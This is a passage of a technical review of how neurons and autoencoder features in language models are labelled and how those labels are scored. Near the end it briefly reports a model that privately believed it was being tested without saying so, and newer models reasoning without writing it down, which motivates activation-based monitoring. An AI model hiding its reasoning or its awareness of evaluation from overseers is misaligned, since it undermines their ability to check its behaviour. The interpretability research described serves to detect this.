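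The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of the text that fitted their labels, and about half of the text that activated them did not fit. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired labels with random neurons, so the labels do describe their neurons to some extent. Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score did not help identify the more accurate labels. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, though this may be partly because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1.

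Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that the labels described the strongest ones. A higher threshold would probably raise recall, because the strongest activations are the most likely to fit the label. Precision could only fall or stay the same, because fewer of the sentences that fit the label would count as active. The test is stricter than OpenAI's claim, but it is the right test for anyone who wants to use a label to predict when a neuron will be active.

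Some labels seem to miss the opposite of what they describe. One neuron has the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team took sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and replaced the adjective with its opposite, here changing "negligible" to "drastic". The neuron was about as active on the new sentences as on the old ones, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. The team found at least six such cases among 100 labels with recall errors.

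GPT-4 labeled another neuron "days of the week", but the neuron is also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on". The days that don't activate it are ones without "on" before them. The label describes the days but omits the preposition before them.

In most of the recall errors, the neurons were active on text unrelated to the label. This text often formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

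Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognize text that fits a label, using the activations of several neurons with similar labels. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier using 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Information about a concept seems to be spread over so many neurons that choosing 16 by their labels worked only slightly better than choosing 16 at random.

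### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can be active on years without affecting what the model does with them. To test whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001" and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". For a neuron labelled "years", the team records its activation on the first prompt and inserts that value while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should complete the second prompt with "2001".

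They used pairs of prompts for several common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels.

| Concept | Share of labels | Example prompt | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |

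For each task, the team formed 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often the swap produced the intended answer. GPT-2 XL answered all the unmodified prompts correctly, so the difficulty of the task could not explain a wrong answer after a swap.

Swapping one neuron would be a harsh test if many neurons carry the same concept, so they also swapped groups, from 1 per cent of the neurons up to all of them. They chose each group by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed words that express the concept.

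On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random neurons. The exception was numbers, where they had more effect than random neurons but still far less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The relevant neurons therefore existed, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to them.

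The comparison with activation-based selection somewhat favours that method, because it used activations on the words in the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from unrelated excerpts. The comparison with random neurons doesn't have this problem and is stronger evidence against the labels. On most of these tasks, choosing which neurons to edit at random would have worked about as well as using the labels.

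The team found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the intended answer. The label "years" could still be right about when the neuron is active, because if hundreds of neurons carry the year, the others can outweigh the one that was changed. But readers can learn little from such a label about what the neuron contributes. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its summary, giving the example of a neuron active on full stops, which could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count the sentences.

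### Labels that need their own explanations

Some of the errors may come from ambiguous wording in the labels. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark, which ends a sentence but isn't a period. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" has the same problem with 1995.

More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contain the vague phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover Italian food, the ingredients of pizza or both. Even "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003. Huang and colleagues had to decide what a label covered before they could test it, and another team could decide differently and measure a different precision.

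Someone reading the 307,200 stored labels can't clear up a vague one by asking what it means, as people do in conversation. Huang and colleagues consider restricting GPT-4 to a less ambiguous form of English, but readers would need training to understand it. They argue that a formal language with exact meanings, such as a programming language, may then be better.

A formal language would settle whether 1995 fits the label, but a neuron with several unrelated uses would be just as hard to describe. The formulas of Mu and Andreas and the graphs of Foote and colleagues are already exact in this sense, and they fitted many neurons badly too.

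## Recent models: several labels per neuron and labels read from weights

Many of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL failed because the neuron was also active on unrelated text. One remedy is to write several labels for such a neuron. Another is to look for the neuron's uses in its weights instead of in a corpus. Researchers have tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model Meta released in 2024, and they usually compare their results with labels from the research lab Transluce.

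### Transluce's trained labeller

Choi, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons are gated, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the team wrote a separate label for each sign. One neuron's most positive contexts mention the east coast and the eastern Sierra, while its most negative ones are about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. A list of only the most positive contexts would have left out the ones about the Pacific Northwest.

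The contexts came from a large set of chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text. For each end of each neuron, the procedure was:

1. Show 10 to 20 of the top contexts to a labelling model, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a label.
2. Repeat this until there are 25 candidate labels, varying the contexts.
3. Compute each candidate's simulation score on 20 top contexts from a separate part of the corpus and five random excerpts. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

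The last step matters because the candidates' scores differ so much. One neuron's top contexts are in English, Russian and Italian and contain words like "OBTAIN", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". A candidate label about stability and reliability scored 0.08, one about capitalized letters scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The average score of the best candidate kept rising with the number of candidates, but by less and less.

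Choi and colleagues fine-tuned both the labeller and the simulator. The labeller is GPT-4o-mini, trained on the best of 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons. The simulator is Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict a neuron's activation on every token. Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

Four experts wrote trial labels for a comparison with the automatic labels. The expert whose labels scored consistently higher, a member of the team, then labelled 100 random neurons using the same top contexts, and could check a label's simulation score and revise it. On new text, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automatic label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

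The simulator may have favoured the automatic labels because it was trained on labels from a similar model. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The gap shrank, but the automatic labels still scored higher, at 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. The automatic label was also the best of 25 attempts, while the expert's was the best of three on average. It is unclear which would score higher with equal attempts, but at 3.6 minutes per neuron, few people would write 25 labels for each.

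Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these labels describe only the strongest activations. When they used the labels to investigate the model's mistakes, the neurons that mattered were sometimes active at lower levels, where the labels might not apply. They also found that some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text.

### Splitting a neuron into several concepts

*NeuronScope* writes a separate label for each concept it finds. It has four stages:

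1. **Broad labels.** GPT-4o describes the top contexts and includes every plausible cue.
2. **Splitting.** GPT-4o breaks these descriptions into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when …".
3. **Clustering.** A program computes an embedding for each condition, groups the conditions that lie close together, and keeps the most central one from each group.
4. **Refinement.** GPT-4o rewrites each remaining label in up to five rounds. In every round it proposes eight versions, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

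The study covers the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Layer | Concepts per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| 20 | 4.70 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| 31 | 4.48 | 0.364 | 0.411 |

In two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, the system found only 2.2 to 2.5 concepts per neuron, and refinement raised the scores by 0.06 to 0.10.

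The main baseline is the same system without the fourth stage, so the scores measure the benefit of refinement. They don't show whether several labels describe a neuron better than one. On that question, the study only shows some of its labels next to Transluce's, without scores.

Even the benefit of refinement may be smaller than it looks. The system picks the best of up to 40 versions by their score on a set of held-out texts, and the study doesn't describe a separate set for the final scores. If the study used the same texts for both steps, some of the gain comes from picking versions that happened to suit those texts. Choi and colleagues measured this effect for their own best-of-25 labels and found that scores were 0.04 lower on average on fresh text, while the gains from refinement for Llama are only about 0.05.

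The number of concepts also depends on how well the clustering works. Transluce's label for neuron 12085 in layer 5 is the names of certain American towns, such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives the same neuron three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are versions of one concept, from very narrow to very broad. At most one of them can have the right breadth, but the test counts them as three separate concepts.

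Neuron 8893 in layer 5 is another example of how errors pass from stage to stage. GPT-4o first wrote three broad descriptions of it, the first of which was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute". Splitting produced 16 conditions, and clustering reduced them to six. None of the six is about calculation, so the process lost a possible use of the neuron. Two of the final labels are about the start of a comment in computer code, two are about faulty and unfinished code, and another is about oddly placed or empty pairs of double curly braces. The system apparently uses double curly braces to mark active tokens in the text it shows GPT-4o, in which case this label describes the marks rather than the neuron.

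### Finding a neuron's components in its weights

These methods all begin with a corpus, so their labels depend on what it contains. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, instead search for a neuron's separate uses in its weights. Their method, ROTATE, runs no text through the model at this stage.

Besides its two lists of input weights, **w**_gate and **w**_in, a neuron in Llama has a third list, **w**_out, which it adds to the layer's output. Avrahamy and colleagues multiply these lists by the model's table of word scores, U, as Geva and colleagues did with the values of neurons in 2020. The result is one score for each token in the vocabulary:

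**z** = **w**U

The difficulty is that a neuron with several uses gives a mixed list, with high scores for words from all of them. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate the uses with the help of kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

Kurt(**z**) = E[((*z* − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

Here μ is the mean of the scores, σ is their standard deviation and E is the average over the vocabulary. The fourth power gives extreme scores a very large weight. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero.

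Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and a neuron's weights give a score of 5 to ten tokens for weekdays and their abbreviations, 5 to ten metals, and 0 to everything else. The kurtosis of these scores is about 45. If only the weekday tokens scored 5, it would be about 95, and if half the vocabulary did, it would be −2. Changing the weights to favour fewer tokens therefore raises the kurtosis, and here it separates the weekdays from the metals.

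High kurtosis seems to go with having a single meaning. Earlier research had identified, in two models, neurons that each promote one concept. The typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95 per cent in the other.

ROTATE turns the weights **w** into a new list **v** of the same length and adjusts the turn to minimize

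−λ log(1 + Kurt(**v**U)) + 1 − cos(**w**, **v**)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest penalizes moving away from the original weights. Without this penalty, the search could end at any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. If the weekday and metal parts are equally strong and at right angles, turning **w** all the way to the weekdays lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.71, a penalty of 0.29. The logarithm rises by 0.74, so this turn increases the objective if λ is above about 0.4.

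The result is one component, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. The program then ignores the tokens with the most extreme scores, here the weekdays, and searches again from the original weights, which should now lead it to the metals. It repeats the search 50 times for each list of weights.

### Testing the channels

The tests covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder features (its learned directions) most similar to each neuron's weights.

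| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, best autoencoder result | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, channels | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, best autoencoder result | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
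| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Faithfulness is the share of labels that pass a test similar to the one Huang and colleagues used for precision. A language model writes 40 examples that fit a channel's label and 40 that do not. The label passes if the neuron's activation is significantly higher on the examples that fit. This test is easier than the precision test because the neuron can be inactive on many of the fitting examples and still have a higher average activation on them, but the labels for more than half of the channels in Gemma failed.

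To test completeness, Avrahamy and colleagues took texts from the 1,000 that activated each neuron most and matched each text with the neuron's best-aligned channel. A language model then had to pick that channel's label from a list of five, with the other four taken from different neurons.

Removing a channel from a neuron's weights also had the expected effect. The neuron's activation fell close to zero on the texts matched with that channel and hardly changed on the others. The fall is partly built into the test. Without channel **v**, the neuron's gate computes

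**w** · **x** − (**w** · **v**)(**v** · **x**)

and the researchers had matched each text with the channel for which **v** · **x** was largest. The stability on the other texts is better evidence that the channels are separate.

### Comparing the new labels with Transluce's

For 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues then combined each neuron's channel descriptions into two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative. They showed a language model a text that activated the neuron and two competing labels, and asked which label better explained the activation. The model chose labels built from the channels two to three times as often as labels based on top contexts.

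ROTATE's labels had their largest lead over Transluce's on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons, which makes sense because Transluce's labeller was given only the very top contexts. A simpler method used both the top contexts and the words the weights favoured, without separating channels. It nearly tied with ROTATE on the 100 texts with the strongest activations.

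The comparison probably favours ROTATE because every text in it activates the neuron. It therefore tests recall and does not penalize labels for being too broad. The combined labels draw on up to 50 channels, so they have many chances to mention something relevant. Avrahamy and colleagues tested individual channel labels on text that did not fit them, but report no such test for the combined labels.

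ROTATE divides a neuron into channels without using any text, but it still uses top contexts to name them. The language model that names a channel is given the channel's 50 highest-scoring tokens and its top contexts from two million tokens of the Pile. The completeness test and the comparison with Transluce's labels also use strongly activating texts.

### Neurons or autoencoder features

A neuron with five uses may be the wrong thing to label. Many researchers have switched to labeling the features of sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to have one use each. Ye and colleagues tested whether these features are easier to understand than neurons. They also included transcoders, related networks that learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

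In an automatic test, a language model wrote a label for a neuron or feature from some of the texts that activated it, then predicted whether other texts would activate it. One author also judged 50 neurons or features of each kind from Gemma-2-2B by reading the ten texts that activated each one most, without being told where the neuron or feature came from. In the table, "surface" means a pattern such as a particular word, and "concept" means a broader one such as a topic.

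| | Score, Gemma-2-2B | Score, Llama-3.1-8B | Surface | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | – | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 | – | – | – |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons are nearly as interpretable as autoencoder features. The human ratings support this, but a single reader rated 50 neurons and 50 features, too few to reveal a modest difference. The reader could also often recognize the neurons by the size and spread of their activations, so the ratings may not have been completely blind.

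The automatic scores are less favourable to neurons than they look, because in Gemma even neurons with random weights scored 0.679. Trained neurons scored only 0.03 higher, compared with 0.10 for autoencoder features. Most of this gap closed when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. The autoencoder's advantage in this test therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out weak activations, which doesn't require training a second network.

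Autoencoder features did better than neurons at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. They scored 0.17 in Gemma, compared with 0.04 for neurons, and 0.22 in Llama, compared with 0.05. However, Ye and colleagues found this measure very unstable.

The learned features also mostly differ from the neurons. Only 527 of the 9,216 neurons in one Gemma layer had a very similar transcoder feature, and two thirds of the transcoder's features resembled no neuron. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated the neurons' mixed uses or found patterns that the layer itself does not use.

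### A label for most features, a correct one for few

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked how often a plausible label for an autoencoder feature is correct. They used 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and a list of single tokens. For each feature in a random sample, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 was given 30 tokens that activated the feature and 30 that did not. It then either wrote a rule of at most 20 words or answered that there was no clear pattern. The two sets of tokens were similar in length and frequency, so the model could not use these properties to tell them apart.

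In a separate query, the model applied the rule to new tokens without seeing any activations. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating tokens that the rule accepts and the share of other tokens that it rejects. For example, a rule that accepted 80 per cent of the activating tokens and rejected 70 per cent of the others would just pass.

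The model wrote a rule for 79 per cent of the features, but about two thirds of these rules failed on new tokens, so only 26 per cent of the features had a rule that passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that a rule usually describes only the core of what activates a feature.

Because the tokens had no surrounding text, a feature that depends on context would probably fail the test even if a good label exists. But the new tokens were in fixed proportions, which favours broad rules. Suppose a rule accepts 90 per cent of the tokens that activate a feature and 10 per cent of the others. Its precision is 0.90 if both groups are the same size, but only 0.08 if 1 per cent of the vocabulary activates the feature.

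For example, one feature seemed to stand for tokens beginning with "b". A rule for it scored 0.93 on the new tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The feature was also active on tokens like "getBean" and "listBox". "Tokens with the letter 'b' near the start" would be a closer description, but it did not fit well either.

Sometimes the tokens that activated two features together were easier to describe than those that activated either one. For example, one feature was active on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting and arranging. The tokens that activated both were mostly verbs for adding, inserting or deleting, and a rule for them had an F1 of 0.94. Of 120 pairs of features that were often active together, 31 per cent had a good rule for their shared tokens. So a single feature may be too small a unit for some concepts, even when a single neuron responds to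 too many different things.

### Labels at the end of 2026

Researchers still judge features by their top contexts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a language model ten strong activations of each of 1,000 features. The model classifies a feature as conceptual only if one concept fits at least six of the ten and no simpler rule about wording explains them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from a feature's internal representation, then has a language model compare them with examples that activate the feature. Under the instructions for this comparison, a list of unrelated words does not count as a specific explanation, so a good label for a polysemantic feature would get a low rating.

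*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates all the activations at one point in a text into words, instead of labeling neurons or features. The method starts with two copies of the model. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close.

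This method needs no top contexts. Each description covers a single moment in a single text, whereas a neuron's label should hold for every text. Describing a single moment can be more useful for checking a model's behaviour. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

The descriptions could still mislead a reader. The training rewards only reconstruction, so a description can succeed if the second copy can use it for reconstruction, even if a person would understand it differently. Bills and colleagues had the same worry about GPT-4 writing labels for itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

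The largest research teams have changed their priorities accordingly. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct benefits for safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how they work together. It now prioritises research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss misbehaviour. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations.

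## Human judgement and automation compared

Explaining a neuron from the text that activates it most involves four tasks: choosing the text, supplying the possible concepts, naming the pattern and judging the name. People named the patterns in three of the ten studies below, and programs or language models did so in the other seven.

| Study | Unit | Text shown | Who names | What a label can be | Check | Neurons covered |
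|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kádár and colleagues (2016) | hidden unit | 20 windows of three or five words | the researchers | anything a person can describe | none for single labels | lists printed for at most 20 |
| Na and colleagues (2019) | convolution channel | ten sentences | program | word parts, words and phrases from the sentences | selectivity | 64,320 |
| Geva and colleagues (2020) | feed-forward neuron | 25 sentence beginnings | graduate students | anything a person can describe | none for single labels | 160 |
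| Mu and Andreas (2020) | neuron in a classifier | 10,000 sentence pairs, as masks | program | logical formula | intersection over union | up to 1,024 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) | position in a sentence embedding | ten sentences | two annotators per set | any property of three or more sentences | random sentences, random directions, other corpora | 25 |
| Foote and colleagues (2023) | feed-forward neuron | ten passages | program | token graph | precision and recall on ten other top passages | 18,432 |
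| Bills and colleagues (2023) | feed-forward neuron | five excerpts | GPT-4 | English description | simulation score | 307,200 |
| Choi and colleagues (2024) | each end of a feed-forward neuron | 10 to 20 excerpts | fine-tuned language model | English description | simulation score | 458,752 |
| *NeuronScope* (2026) | feed-forward neuron | top contexts | GPT-4o | several English conditions | simulation score | 800 per model |
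| Avrahamy and colleagues (2026) | part of a feed-forward neuron | 50 tokens and top contexts | language model | English description | activations on generated examples | 400 |

The studies done by hand cover at most 160 neurons, and the largest automatic one covers 458,752. People who labelled neurons by hand mostly judged their own labels by eye as they wrote them, while the automatic methods compute a score. In several of the later studies, a language model writes the label and another model predicts the activations used to compute the score, so a person may never read the label.

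### What people still decide

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues rate methods for scale and for whether they need a human in the loop. They give low ratings for scale to the word windows of Kádár and colleagues, the coloured passages of Karpathy and colleagues and the constructed inputs of Poerner and colleagues, and they list all three as needing a human. They give high ratings for scale to the parse-tree phrases of Na and colleagues and the masks of Mu and Andreas, and list neither as needing a human.

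The survey rates some methods "high" for scale even though a person must interpret their results. These methods group neurons with similar activations or look for neurons that reappear in several networks. They presumably rate high because the person can read a few groups instead of every neuron.

The two automatic methods run without human involvement, but people made many of the decisions beforehand. Na and colleagues chose the datasets, the parser, the number of labels per unit and the score, after rejecting four other scores that favoured long phrases. Their idea of a plausible label therefore influenced the labels of all 64,320 units. Mu and Andreas drew up the list of about 4,000 concepts and decided that any activation above zero would count as active.

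People also choose the instructions and examples that a language model needs to explain neurons. Choi and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the text that activates a neuron most, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that a later, broader comparison of prompts on autoencoder features sometimes contradicted their results.

The choice of corpus can matter a great deal. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, measured its effect with a method called Summarize and Score (SASC). It labels any function *f* that turns a text into a single number, such as a neuron's average activation:

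1. Run every three-word sequence in a corpus through *f*, and show GPT-3 a random 30 of the top 50.
2. Have GPT-3 write five candidate labels.
3. For each candidate, have GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit the label and ten that do not.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score, (mean of *f* on fitting sentences − mean of *f* on the others) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of *f* over the corpus.

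To test SASC, the team built 54 artificial functions, each of which gives high values for text about a known subject, such as sports. SASC found the correct label 88 per cent of the time when the corpus covered the right subject, but only 67 per cent of the time when the corpus was chosen at random from the 54 datasets. Adding random noise three times as large as σ to the function's values lowered the success rate almost as much, to 68 per cent.

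Testing the candidates also helped. Without the scores from step 4, the success rate was 75 per cent with the right corpus and 54 per cent with a random one.

### Eighteen scores put to the test

Since a score often decides which label survives, it should be higher for a correct label than for one that is too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for this. They started with a neuron and the correct concept for it, and changed which inputs counted as fitting the concept:

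- **Missing labels:** each fitting input loses its mark with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dogs" for a neuron that responds to all pets.
- **Extra labels:** randomly chosen inputs gain a mark until about twice as many have one. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals".

Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts fit a label, and the neuron's activation is 1 on those 20 and 0 on the rest. Every score in the table below is then 1 for the correct label. The two middle columns give the scores after the number of marks is halved or doubled, and the last two give the share of real neurons whose score fell.

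| Score | Example, half the marks | Example, twice the marks | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | 0.99 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | about 0.6 | usually 1 | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
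| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 0.51 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the label correctly predicts whether the neuron activates. Mean activation difference is the neuron's mean activation on texts that fit the label minus its mean activation on texts that don't. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision at different levels of recall.

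A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. It had to do so for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly. Only the last five scores in the table passed.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. In the example, accuracy falls by 0.01 when half the marks disappear, because the label and the neuron still agree on 990 texts. If the concept fitted only one text in 1,000, accuracy would fall by about 0.0005, too little to count. Mean activation difference has the same weakness, because a few unmarked texts hardly change the average of the others. For concepts that fit more than 10 per cent of inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels.

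In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation passed when computed over all inputs, but failed when half the sample came from the neuron's top inputs and half was random. OpenAI's simulation score for GPT-2 XL usually uses such a mix, with five top excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues show how this can miss a label's errors. If a neuron is active on "2000" but not on "2001", the label "years 2000 and 2001" can still get a perfect score unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5 per cent.

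In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how well the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88. Intersection over union and F1 reached 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation over top-activating and random inputs 0.66. Both correlation scores use the same formula, so the drop from 0.88 to 0.66 comes entirely from the choice of inputs.

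### Hand-read lists and the selectivity score

Checking a label only against top contexts measures recall, so the failure with extra labels also applies to the lists from the captions study and to the share of prefixes that Geva's students could assign to a pattern. Random sentences, like those that Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in, show how easily readers find patterns where there are none, but not whether readers have described a real pattern too broadly or too narrowly.

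The selectivity score in the parse-tree study probably has the opposite bias. This is an inference, because Oikarinen and colleagues did not test it. Selectivity is the difference between two mean activations divided by the unit's range. The range is the same for all of a unit's labels, so when both means come from training sentences, selectivity is a rescaled mean activation difference.

Suppose a unit's activations range from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.50 on sentences with a modal verb, which make up 12 per cent of the corpus, and 0.05 on the rest. A label covering all modal verbs has a selectivity of 0.45. The label "should", if it covers a sixth of the modal-verb sentences, has a selectivity of 0.40. Recall falls from 1 to 0.17, but selectivity falls by only 0.05. A similar bias led Na and colleagues to reject selectivity as a way of choosing labels.

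SASC's score is also closely related to mean activation difference, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, who explain that tests on generated text tend to need such scores. These tests typically count a text as fitting a label only if a language model wrote it for that label, although some of the other texts may fit too. The score therefore has to tolerate fitting texts that were not counted, which makes it also tolerate labels that are too narrow.

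### Human and machine labels compared directly

Singh and colleagues compared SASC's labels with 31 human labels from an earlier study of BERT. The labels were for "transformer factors", which are learned directions similar to autoencoder features, not single neurons. SASC's label scored higher in 61 per cent of cases, and its labels averaged 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the human labels.

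| SASC | Human (shortened) |
|---|---|
| leaving or being left | the verb "left" |
| specific dates or months | pairs of years that name football seasons |
| versions or translations | repetitive structure detector. |
| publishing, media, or awards | an institution and its abbreviation |

This is weak evidence that the machine's labels are better. A result of 61 per cent is about 19 wins to 12, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. The difference in the averages is stronger evidence, but SASC had used the same score to pick the best of five labels, and the human labels had not been selected this way. Some of the human labels are also hard to test with this score. Scoring "repetitive structure detector" requires GPT-3 to write sentences with a repetitive structure, and if it fails, a correct label gets a low score. Singh and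 colleagues conclude only that the two sets can be of similar quality, which the evidence supports.

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with methods that rank neurons for a given concept. Researchers usually test such a ranking by training a classifier on the top neurons. With 30 neurons from BERT, two methods that used classifiers to choose the neurons reached 93 and 95 per cent accuracy, and two that did not use classifiers reached 91 and 92 per cent. A classifier given 100 random neurons also reached 92 per cent. Since nobody has a list of correct answers, Fan and colleagues suggest measuring how far the methods agree with each other instead, although methods can also agree because they share a mistake.

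Choi and colleagues also found that automatic labels for Llama neurons scored higher than an expert's, but the automatic labels were again the best of more attempts than the expert's.

A person's label can also score badly because the person predicts activations poorly from it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people and the language model Gemma to label two autoencoder features of an image network and then predict their activations. Most of the people identified the concepts, "branches" and "water", much as Gemma did. Gemma scored better, even though it worked from captions, and people found predicting activations much harder than naming the concepts. Seven of the 16 people did better than Gemma at recognizing cases with no activation. Two features are too few for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that a simulation score depends on the predictor's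 skill as well as the label.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, evaluated features without labels. They showed a judge five short texts, four of which activated an autoencoder feature, and asked which one did not. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On 56 features of a small language model, the human judges, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations.

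Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its success rates for the features correlated with the human ones at 0.85. Two human judges correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set, so at this task the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Where the model and people differed, people mostly found the features easier to understand, which is some evidence against the worry that models find patterns no person could see. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded only 27 per cent of the time and would be a poor substitute for a human judge.

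Machines can also group related features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared automatic groups of features with groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated. The automatic groups were as easy to interpret as the human ones, or slightly easier. But a language model described both sets of groups, so the study compared only how the features were grouped, not how the groups were named.

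### Paying people to look beyond the top contexts

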